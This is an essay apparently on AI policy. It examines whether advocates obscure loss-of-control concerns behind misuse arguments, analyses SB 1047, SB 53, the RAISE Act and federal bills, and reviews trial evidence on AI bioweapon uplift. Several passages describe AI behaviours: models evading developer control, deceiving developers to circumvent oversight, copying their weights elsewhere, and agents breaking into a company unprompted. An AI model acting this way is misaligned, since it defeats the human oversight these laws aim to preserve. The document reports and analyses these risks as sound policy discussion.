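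Securing model weights is more complicated because the cost depends on the thief. A company can keep out ordinary criminals fairly cheaply, and preventing theft probably justifies that expense by itself, at least for a model that could do serious harm in the wrong hands. Defending against a foreign intelligence service costs far more. At that level the clause may resemble the joint clause in the table, worth the money only to someone who also counts the chance that a model will copy itself elsewhere. The two purposes can also require different protections. A model already runs on the company's own computers, so barriers against outsiders won't stop it from copying itself elsewhere, while a limit on how much data can leave those computers helps prevent both theft and self-copying. Neither of the two agreements involving Kokotajlo mentions weight security, so there is less evidence that people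 with opposed forecasts would accept the same rule on it.

Limits on a developer's internal use of its models probably fail if their advocates mention only misuse by outsiders. A terrorist can't get help from a model that only the company's staff can use, unless he steals it or has an accomplice inside. But B has a strong reason to care about internal use, because a model could do a lot of damage while helping to build its successor. An advocate who asks A for a cap on automated AI research because of bioweapons is therefore offering something close to the one-sided clause.

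There are other reasons for such limits, but an advocate has to state them. Ball and Kokotajlo worried that a company might build an enormously capable system in near secrecy, giving too much power to the few people who knew about it. Abusing that power would be misuse, though it would have little to do with the terrorists in the adviser's talk. Their argument also supports disclosure, which they proposed, better than it supports a cap.

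Narayanan and Kapoor, two well-known skeptics of imminent superintelligence, joined the *AI 2027* authors in saying that rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous. Both groups also said that current AI systems shouldn't have autonomous control over data centers or technology companies, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, meaning it may not behave as its developers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted these loss-of-control reasons even though they think AI's benefits and risks come from deploying it rather than developing it. That view might seem to make them unlikely supporters of any rule on internal use. An adviser who wants such rules might therefore have more success arguing for them openly than she expects.

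### Thresholds, enforcement and repeal

Critics can object that even after legislators agree on a clause, someone still has to decide which companies it covers, which violations to pursue and when to repeal it. The hidden disagreement about the reason for the clause may return with each of these decisions.

Suppose the shared clause covers only the largest developers, and A proposes extending it to smaller ones because criminals use their models too. Using invented figures again, the extension costs another $30 million and averts $50 million in misuse losses but only $5 million in loss-of-control losses. For B, the whole clause now costs $70 million and averts $65 million, so she votes against a law she would have supported without the extension.

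People are already arguing over what should trigger these rules. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that laws for frontier AI cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. B could easily accept that, since a large developer may be running its most dangerous model privately. A has more reason to hesitate, because a small company's model might still help a terrorist. Either could decide otherwise, and there are other arguments for regulating companies, but their different fears incline them toward different triggers.

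Enforcement may be even harder. An agency with ten investigators can assign them to suspicious customers or to what models do inside the laboratory. If the statute requires only "reasonable care," the agency's staff will make that choice, and legislators may discover years later that they had agreed on very little. The vague mandates Sunstein described have this problem. Repeal raises a similar one. If better vaccines make engineered pandemics much less frightening, A may want to let the law expire just when B thinks it is becoming most useful.

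Maas and Stix advised agreeing on something concrete, such as a certification scheme with named tests. A precise statute can set the threshold in advance and a date for reviewing the law, but it can't determine which cases an agency pursues. This objection therefore weakens the defence most for broad grants of power and least for measures like whistleblower protection, which employees can often use without waiting for a regulator to act.

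### When the evidence changes

The coalition can also break up because one member gets new evidence. Suppose new experiments show that models help attackers much less than A believed, and the misuse benefit of the shared clause falls from $90 million to $30 million. B's column doesn't change, but A now wants to repeal the clause because it costs $40 million.

Sunstein saw some of this flexibility as an advantage. He thought incompletely theorized agreements leave people open to new facts, while a complete theory can become rigid. The 2025 statement took a similar view and said its authors were working on ways to measure which of their forecasts was coming true. If A was wrong about misuse, he should change his mind, and that alone doesn't mean the agreement has failed.

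A law with two independent reasons behind it can also survive the failure of one. After the misuse case collapses, the shared clause still averts $60 million in loss-of-control losses, which is more than it costs. A may disagree with that reason, but if he has always known about it, he can see why B wants to keep the law. If he has heard only about misuse, he will probably conclude that nothing is left to justify it. An advocate who brings up takeover at that point will seem to be inventing an excuse, even if she has feared it for twenty years. By staying silent, the adviser therefore gives up one of the main practical advantages of having allies with different reasons.

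### Silence about theory and concealment of purpose

The hardest objection for the adviser to answer is that Sunstein's agreements seem to require people to know they disagree. He described ordinary people who agree not to say much about the Middle East or gay marriage, out of respect for each other's convictions. They can do that only because each knows roughly what the other thinks, and someone who doesn't know about a disagreement can't agree to set it aside.

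The adviser also leaves out a prediction about what AI systems will do, whereas Sunstein's judges leave out large theories of justice or liberty. That prediction is a large part of why she wants the law, and the staff might share all her values and still want to know it. Maas and Stix extended Sunstein's idea to scientific uncertainty, so a disagreement about facts doesn't exclude her case. But in their proposal, the two communities negotiate as separate groups, each aware that the other has its own concerns.

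Not mentioning a theory is different from hiding a purpose. Suppose the adviser believes extinction would be so terrible because future generations matter as much as people alive today. She can leave that out of a meeting about incident reports, just as a colleague can leave out his religion. But suppose she also expects the reports to build a case for halting AI development, and wants the law mainly for that reason. The staff would then be voting on a first step without knowing where she hopes it leads. Sunstein's argument justifies the first omission fairly well but does very little to justify the second. Leaving out an ordinary fear of AI takeover falls somewhere between the two.

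A defender could answer that people don't have to give every reason for a law whenever they argue for it. Someone who supports the endangered species law for the sake of medicine doesn't first list the religious arguments for it. This answer seems right when the other reasons are common knowledge, or when the adviser's organization has published her reasons and she would give them if asked. It is less convincing when the staff have never heard of the fear and have no particular reason to look for it.

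Advocates can often disclose a second reason for a rule without explaining superintelligence at length. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for rules on the most capable models, said these models could pose severe risks to public safety, "be it via misuse or accident." A reader might not guess that "accident" could include an AI takeover, so some critics would want a fuller disclosure. But a legislator can see from the phrase that misuse isn't the only danger the proposal addresses, and she can ask what the other one is.

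## What the bills and their sponsors said about loss of control

California's and New York's laws on frontier models, and several of the federal bills, contain clauses about models that act without supervision or get out of their developers' control, so anyone who suspects that a bill is secretly about AI takeover can check its text. The sponsors' public statements didn't always match the text. The biggest mismatch came in 2024, when State Senator Scott Wiener was trying to pass SB 1047.

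### The text of SB 1047

The bill would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms." The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defines four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts "with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it
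- other harms to public safety that are about as bad

The weapons clause is mainly about misuse. The cyberattack clause covers both misuse and loss of control, because it applies whether a model gives someone precise instructions for an attack or conducts the attack itself.

The third clause comes closest to loss of control, but it doesn't require the model to disobey anyone. If a fraudster tells a model to empty thousands of bank accounts and then leaves it alone for a week, the model is acting with limited oversight but doing exactly what its user wants. A model that emptied the accounts on its own initiative would also meet the definition. Wiener's office called this kind of harm "automated crime," which is accurate but probably made most people think of the fraudster.

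Other parts of the bill are harder to explain as measures against misuse. The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown," which meant stopping a model's training as well as turning off the copies they controlled. Customers can't use a model that is still in training, so a developer worried only about bad customers would have little reason to stop the training. Theft might be a reason, but dangerous behavior by the model is a more obvious one.

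Developers would also have had to report incidents that increased the risk of a critical harm. These included theft and malicious use, but also the "escape" of a model's weights and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user." The drafters probably wouldn't have thought of that last category if they had cared only about terrorists.

The bill's findings, the opening passage in which legislators explain why they are acting, were narrower. They warned that AI "not properly subject to human controls" might "be used to create novel threats to public safety and security," and the only examples were weapons. "Human controls" could allude to an AI takeover, but it could as easily mean ordinary regulation.

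Nate Soares complained that SB 1047 alluded at most very faintly to an extinction threat. He was right about the bill's findings, and its definition of critical harm doesn't mention extinction either. His complaint is less fair as a description of the shutdown and reporting duties, which would have been useful against a model that nobody could control.

The $500 million threshold doesn't show that the drafters weren't thinking about extinction. Although that loss is tiny by comparison, a drafter who feared takeover above everything else might have chosen the same number. A legislature can't usefully set the threshold at extinction, because nobody would be left to enforce the law.

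The critic who defended the bill against Soares said that acquaintances who had worked on it were happy to call it ridiculous that AI companies faced no constraints on extreme risks. Soares answered that saying this in conversation is very different from writing it into the draft. He guessed that the drafters would have written a very different bill if they had believed the whole world knew how reckless the race to superintelligence was. He allowed that the text might reflect what Wiener wanted, and he commended Wiener for trying to deal with smaller threats too. The distinction matters for the charge of concealment because every legislator votes on the text, including those who took no part in such conversations.

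### How Wiener described the bill

Wiener first published an outline in September 2023 as a placeholder bill, SB 294. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, described it in general terms as a way to make AI labs test their most advanced models "rigorously for safety risks." MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quoted a supporter, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, who said that waiting for harm before regulating advanced AI would be "unacceptably dangerous" and warned about "uncontrolled AI development."

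By the summer of 2024 the message was more specific. When the final version of the bill passed in August, Senator Scott Wiener's office said in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* that the bill would protect society from AI "being used to conduct cyberattacks on critical infrastructure," to develop weapons of mass destruction or to "unleash automated crime." The release cited a survey in which 73% of AI researchers were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would fall into the hands of dangerous groups, but it didn't mention models escaping or resisting control. After Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, the office repeated the list almost word for word in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

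In a podcast interview, Frazier, Wiener and Patja's *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (2024), Wiener, speaking off the cuff, summed up critical harm as weapons, cybercrime, damage to critical infrastructure and harms of a similar scale. He left out even automated crime, but he was answering a question about national security, so the omission may mean little. A few minutes later he spoke of designing a model to reduce the risk "that the model will shut down the grid," which makes the model sound like the attacker. He may not have thought it important to distinguish an attack by a model from an attack by a person using one.

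He chose his words about extinction more carefully. He told the journalist Kelsey Piper, "I'm not a doomer in any respect" (Piper, 2024). In his August letter to Representative Zoe Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, he wrote that "Terminator" risks weren't the bill's focus and called the harms he had in mind "catastrophic (though not necessarily existential)."

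Someone who read only Wiener's letter to Lofgren would have concluded that loss of control had little to do with the bill, although Wiener didn't say that takeover was impossible or that the bill would do nothing about it. In the section on the shutdown duty, he explained that developers needn't shut down copies they no longer possessed, but he never explained why a developer might need to shut down a model.

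Wiener may have believed all of this, in which case his stated reasons for the bill were his real ones. He told Piper that the ideas came out of dinners he held in early 2023 with AI researchers and startup founders. He also told her that he had rejected licensing and strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm even if they had been careful, and that companies wouldn't need anyone's permission to release a model. A senator who privately expected AI to kill everyone would probably have wanted more than that, but might have settled for what could pass, so this is only modest evidence that Wiener was sincere.

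Some of the bill's backers saw it differently. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which the blogger Scott Alexander published after the veto, describes the bill as an attempt to reduce the risk of "AI-caused existential catastrophes." Most of the post comes from anonymous people in the campaign. It tells of a woman who was asked to explain AI risk to a state senator and learned a few months later that he had taken her pitch to heart.

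Some supporters thought the bill was meant to prevent existential catastrophe, while Wiener, its author, told a member of Congress that existential risk wasn't its focus. This could be what Sunstein called an incompletely theorized agreement, with Wiener wanting the law because of bioweapons and his allies wanting it because of AI takeover, though the public mostly heard Wiener's reasons.

### What California legislators could have known

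Legislators also had a staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), written before a hearing on June 18, 2024. It opens with a letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies. The risks they described included inequality, misinformation and people losing control of autonomous AI systems, "potentially resulting in human extinction."

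This is the best evidence against the claim that anyone hid the issue from the legislature. The committee's staff, not Wiener, chose the quotation, but an Assembly member who read only the first page of the analysis would have seen it. Reporters noticed the issue too. Pluribus News' *California senator urges passage of pioneering AI safety bill* said the bill's goal was to make sure that powerful models "do not go rogue."

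Another clue was that Wiener's August release named the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor. The fund is the political arm of the nonprofit that organized a 2023 public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, and newspapers around the world covered it. But in the release, the nonprofit's director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke only of the need to "mitigate the risk of critical harm."

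Hendrycks is a clearer example of the framing gap than Wiener, because he had put his name to a warning about extinction and then promoted the bill in milder language. He hadn't hidden his fear, and any legislator who wondered what the Center for AI Safety wanted could have found out quickly. But legislators who had never heard of the group had no particular reason to look.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

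The findings of Wiener's next bill, SB 53 (2025), explicitly list "loss of control" as an example of catastrophic risk, alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. They describe concern about such risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions" (reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model has to be doing one of three things:

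- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

The last item had no counterpart in SB 1047's definition of critical harm. It distinguishes obedient models from disobedient ones much better than the clause about limited oversight did. The fraudster's model isn't evading his control, although it might be evading its developer's.

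SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they manage the risks of using their models internally, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms." They must send summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Misuse by outsiders does little to justify these rules, and the quoted clause explicitly refers to loss of control.

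Although SB 53 names loss of control and the campaign for SB 1047 barely mentioned it, SB 1047 would probably have required reports of more cases. Under SB 53, a developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that escaped and broke into another company without injuring anyone might therefore not trigger a report. SB 1047 would have required a report of any unrequested autonomous behavior that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.

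Wiener was also more direct in promoting SB 53. His office's *What They Are Saying* listed "loss of model control" among the incidents that companies would have to report. Zeff's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* reports that he told TechCrunch in September 2025 that AI safety was an important and "in some ways, existential" conversation about the future. He didn't say whether he meant extinction.

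One reason for the change may be that he could now cite respected sources, which made him much harder to dismiss as a crank. SB 53's findings credit a working group on frontier AI that Newsom had convened, and their wording closely resembles that of the first International AI Safety Report, which had an advisory panel from 30 countries. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect the following January.

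New York's RAISE Act went through two versions. The one that legislators passed in June 2025, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), has no legislative findings. It defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused either by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model that acts with "no meaningful human intervention" and does what would be a crime if a person did it. Its most explicit language about control is in the rules for safety plans, which required developers to test whether a model could "evade the control of its large developer or user" in a way that made critical harm more likely.

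Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December 2025, but the legislature then rewrote it. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The new text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's three categories of catastrophic risk, including evasion of control, almost word for word.

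New York's bill also copies some of California's findings. Legislators kept the warning that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic risks" but dropped the rest of the sentence, which named loss of control. They also dropped the examples of misuse, such as bioweapons, so they were probably editing for length or caution rather than trying to hide a concern about loss of control.

The sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, mentioned both misuse and loss of control but put misuse first. Their December release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), begins with bioweapons and automated crime. The next paragraph quotes the international report's warning about "society losing control over general-purpose AI." When the bill passed the Senate in June, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025) compared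 using AI without safeguards to letting a child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags, which could apply to either risk.

### Open discussion in Congress

U.S. senators had heard about AI takeover well before SB 1047 existed. In July 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. All three had signed the extinction statement two months earlier. Russell asked how people could keep power forever over machines more powerful than themselves.

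In his written testimony, Amodei sorted the risks by when he expected them and put loss of control in the long term. He said that, at the extreme, a sufficiently powerful AI might threaten humanity as a whole. He then focused on the misuse of biology, which he thought could become a serious danger within two or three years. His testimony shows how an advocate can argue mainly from misuse without hiding a fear of losing control of AI. He gave that fear a few sentences, explained why he was moving on, and left senators free to ask about it.

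Wiener's letter to Lofgren cited the same testimony a year later, but only as evidence that Anthropic was worried about weapons.

In September 2025 two leaders of that subcommittee, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing program at the Department of Energy that developers would have to take part in before releasing an advanced model. The program would assess the risk of adversaries turning a model into a weapon and of "loss-of-control" scenarios. It would also help Congress judge whether AI might become superintelligent, escape human oversight or threaten humanity's existence.

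Hawley's public case was broader and less dramatic, covering national security, civil liberties and worker protection as well as testing. The senators hardly disguised that the bill addressed superintelligence, though someone who had heard only Hawley's public case might have been surprised to find it there. The bill hadn't become law by December 2026.

### The shutdown bill of July 2026

After the break-in at Hugging Face, loss of control became the main argument for some bills. According to Roll Call, the "kill switch" bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company without a working switch could owe up to $2 million a day in penalties, and one that disobeyed a shutdown order could owe up to $20 million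 a day.

Lieu said that AI systems might "even resist human intervention." Moran, a Republican, said that AI should keep advancing but that people had to remain able to control what they build. Neither presented the bill as mainly a defense against terrorists. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, also supported the bill and said that no law guaranteed a company could shut down a system that "slips out of human control."

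The bill would let the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency decide which companies, models and incidents it covers, so a later administration could apply it mostly to hacking by criminals or mostly to rogue models. Voters would at least know from the sponsors that they wanted it for rogue models. The bill hadn't passed by early December, and Hashim and colleagues didn't include it among the three frontier bills they considered serious.

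### The Senate talks and the Democrats' proposals

The Senate talks of September 2026 are harder to judge because the negotiators hadn't published any text. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to try to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it considered unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court.

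Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz were running the talks with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Cruz wrote on X that they were working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

Cruz described the risk only as misuse, and he is much more likely to have meant what he said about weapons than to have been hiding a fear of takeover by a superintelligence. Two years earlier he had accused the Biden administration of using safety as a guise for censorship, and he had warned that regulation would put the United States behind China. Others who wanted the same duty of care could have cited misuse while privately worrying about loss of control, since a power to block unsafe models would be useful against both risks. The talks had stalled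 by the end of the month.

Democrats were involved in all three bills that Hashim and colleagues considered serious in early December. The SAFE AI Act, which Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer outlined with the Republican Celeste Maloy, is the most explicit about loss of control, both in its limits on automated AI research and in Jacobs's public arguments for it.

On December 4, the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) described a wider effort among Democrats. "Worst harms" could include either misuse or loss of control, as "catastrophic risk" does in many of these bills. None of the three bills had become law.

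### Where the charge of hiding fits

The table compares the main texts with the reasons their sponsors gave in public.

| Law and status in December 2026 | Stated purpose | Misuse limb | Loss-of-control limb | Sponsors' public reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed September 2024) | Avoid the most severe risks, with weapons as the examples | Weapons; cyberattacks | Serious crimes by a model with limited oversight; shutdown duty | Weapons, cyberattacks and automated crime; existential risk "not the focus" |
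| SB 53, California (in force) | Transparency about catastrophic risks from malicious use and malfunctions | Expert-level help with weapons | Cyberattacks or crimes without oversight; evading control | Transparency; reports of incidents, including loss of control |
| RAISE Act, New York (signed; takes effect January 2027) | Transparency about catastrophic risks, with no examples | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Bioweapons and automated crime first, then loss of control |
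| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, U.S. Senate (not passed) | Test advanced AI and inform Congress about its risks | Weaponization by adversaries | Loss-of-control scenarios; superintelligence | National security, civil liberties and jobs |
| Lieu–Moran bill, U.S. House (not passed) | Make sure that developers can shut models down | Possibly other emergencies, which an agency would define | Shutdown orders after a loss of control | Models that go rogue or resist people |
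| Senate duty-of-care draft (talks stalled; no text) | Prevent catastrophic risks | Unpublished | Unpublished | Biological and nuclear threats (Cruz); government testing (Klobuchar) |

A crime that a model commits without oversight appears in the loss-of-control column, but it could also be misuse, as with the fraudster.

The charge of hiding an aim doesn't fit any of the published texts very well. SB 1047 comes closest, but it is more accurate to say that the bill included the aim and the campaign played it down. Wiener's statement that existential risk wasn't the focus is defensible as a description of the critical harms, most of which involve weapons or cyberattacks, but it doesn't describe the shutdown duty well. A legislator who relied on his press releases would have misunderstood part of the bill unless they also read the committee's analysis.

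The RAISE Act's sponsors also led with misuse, but they raised loss of control in the next paragraph of the same release. It seems unreasonable to call that emphasis concealment. A critic could claim that anyone hid the concern about control in SB 53 or the Lieu–Moran bill only by ignoring both the bills' text and what their sponsors said.

A critic could still say that "loss of control" is a euphemism. A senator might take it to mean a software failure that disrupts a company for a week, when some of the people who want the law are thinking of the end of humanity. This objection is stronger than the claim that bills omit the subject. SB 53 sets its threshold at 50 people or $1 billion, and nothing in its findings or definitions indicates that some supporters expect a far larger disaster. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill avoids the problem by referring directly to existential threats.

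## How strong the evidence is for misuse and for loss of control

In 2023, the adviser in the opening example could have said she talked about bioweapons because the evidence for them was better. Several papers seemed to show chatbots helping amateurs plan a pandemic, and hardly anyone could point to an AI system that had escaped its developer. By late 2026, however, AI agents had broken into a real company that nobody had told them to attack, and the largest laboratory trial had found no significant sign that AI helps beginners make a virus.

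If the evidence of misuse alone would justify a provision, critics gain little by showing that its supporters also fear loss of control. And if models have already escaped their developers' control, critics can't dismiss all of that fear as a contested doctrine.

### The 2023 papers on AI and bioterrorism

In November 2023 a forum essay, *Propaganda or Science*, checked the evidence behind a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which had argued that some highly capable models might be too dangerous to release openly. The essay's author followed every citation about biological risk they could find, looking for evidence that a model gives people information they couldn't easily find elsewhere, and that a lack of information, rather than of equipment or skill, is what stops would-be attackers from making a weapon.

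Almost none of the citations met this standard. Anthropic had warned that its models might soon help attackers, but outsiders couldn't see the data. Most of the other citations traced back to one experiment, in which students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses and discussed ways to get them. No comparison group tried to find the same information with a search engine, so the experiment couldn't show whether the chatbots had made it easier to find.

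A second experiment, apparently by the same team, had the same flaw. People with some knowledge of biology questioned two versions of Llama 2, a model anyone could download, about the 1918 influenza virus and found several, but not all, of the steps for obtaining it. The researchers had already found every step in published sources.

The critic also noted that Open Philanthropy had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two of the first experiment's authors worked. It had also given at least $5 million to GovAI and at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety, which cited the same experiment. The critic thought the missing control groups might be an honest oversight, or the funder might have paid for citations to support a ban it already wanted, but suspected the truth was somewhere in between.

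A shared funder helps explain why the same few papers kept citing one another, but it doesn't show that anyone doubted the danger. The missing control group is a more serious problem, because an experiment that can't produce a reassuring result is a weak test of the danger.

One of the second paper's authors agreed in a reply under the essay that a search-engine control would have made the study much more rigorous, and said the team had discussed one and decided against it. The author also agreed that the paper didn't establish that current open models significantly increased the risk of bioterrorism, but stood by the warning about future models. In the author's view, a model is useful mainly as a cheap tutor that can answer the questions a beginner would otherwise take to a senior student. The critic answered that a tutor in ordinary biotechnology would be nearly as useful to a terrorist,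 who could ask any model innocent-sounding questions.

Other commenters pointed out that the policy paper hadn't called for a ban on existing models, as a footnote in it made explicit. The correction is fair, but it also means the policy argument rested on a forecast. An adviser who told a senator in 2023 that experiments had shown AI helping amateurs build bioweapons would have been overstating the evidence. If she had said that this might happen within a few years, her claim would have been much better supported.

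The same distinction weakens an argument in *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson*, which ITIF, a technology policy think tank, published in April 2024. ITIF accused experts of an "about-face." RAND had concluded that current models didn't increase the risk of a biological attack, and a congressionally mandated commission had found no significant increase. OpenAI had tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 points for the students, and neither gain was statistically significant.

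But these studies tested the models available at the time, and Dario Amodei had told the Senate in July 2023 that he was worried about models two or three years away. RAND's finding was compatible with his forecast. ITIF had a stronger case when it said that nobody had yet produced evidence that would justify banning open models.

### Controlled trials since then

Amodei's two-to-three-year window opened in the summer of 2025, just as Active Site, a nonprofit, began the largest trial of the question so far. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the best models from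 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% to 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. It also got further through nearly every procedure, including those that few people finished. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A huge benefit is therefore unlikely, but the range includes both a substantial benefit and a small harm.

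The trial couldn't narrow the range much because so few people completed the core tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of success, nine or ten of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed them, and the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Outside forecasters also overestimated the novices. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records. Hong and colleagues report that forecasters expected, on average, 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed.

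The trial's design addresses much of the 2023 criticism. It had a control group, and the researchers registered their main measure in advance. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Each had a representative on the advisory board, and the researchers consulted them about the design but gave them no authority over it. A biosecurity funder would probably have found an alarming result more useful, but the team published an unalarming one.

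People disagree about why the models helped so little. A common explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people get from practice and can't easily learn from text. That fits with both groups in the trial calling YouTube their most helpful resource. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' notebooks and chat logs and found that the models had often given bad advice.

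Their best example is choosing which pieces of DNA to join, a step that participants could have done entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had also requested several wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 people made their last attempt with the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of them succeeded. So as many as 41% of those with the right plan may have managed the hands-on part, though people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. They expect a new trial could find a larger benefit, but nobody has published one on this scale.

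In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They draw on their own experience rather than trial data, and like Rodriguez they write for SecureBio, which has been warning about this danger since 2023. They get some support from the fact that more than half of the trial's internet group learned to grow cells, which experts had thought required a mentor.

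The evidence that AI helps with planning is much stronger. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). The AI group beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models alone often did better still, so many participants weren't getting the most out of them. Several of the authors work at SecureBio, which this time included the control group it had left out in 2023. The study's main weakness is that only ten people answered all the multiple-choice and written questions.

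Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported a similar effect. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recovering a virus. By contrast, in November 2026 the AI developer Reflection compared its new model with a rival, Kimi K3, and concluded that neither gave novices material help in planning a biological weapon. But Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the sample was small, that one outlier affected the results and that nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

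Novices may also be the wrong people to study, because a trained biologist can ask better questions and is more likely to notice a wrong answer. In Anthropic's test of its Claude Mythos Preview model, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it on plans for a catastrophic biological scenario, though even the best plans weren't fully workable. There seems to be no published trial of whether AI helps experts in a physical laboratory.

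Anthropic has found trained scientists using its models in worrying ways. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes the five biological cases in that report. In one, a group tied to a military research institute wanted help with a grant application for work that could make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more harmful or quicker to spread. When Claude refused, the group took the request to another company's model. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar, told Gounder that nobody could tell from these cases whether the research was connected to a weapons program. Scientists who evade a company's restrictions may be hiding something or may just want the best tools.

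None of these people resembles the amateur in the adviser's talk. For now, she can say that AI clearly helps beginners plan dangerous work, that nobody has shown it helps them much with the lab work itself, and that the models in the main trial are more than a year old. This is a good reason to keep testing, but a weaker one for a rule that would be expensive even if the danger never arrived. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends developing safeguards before a trial finds an urgent need for them, which makes sense for the cheaper safeguards.

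### Cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026

Investigators have recorded attacks by people using AI to hack, and the evidence changed quickly. On September 22, 2026, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

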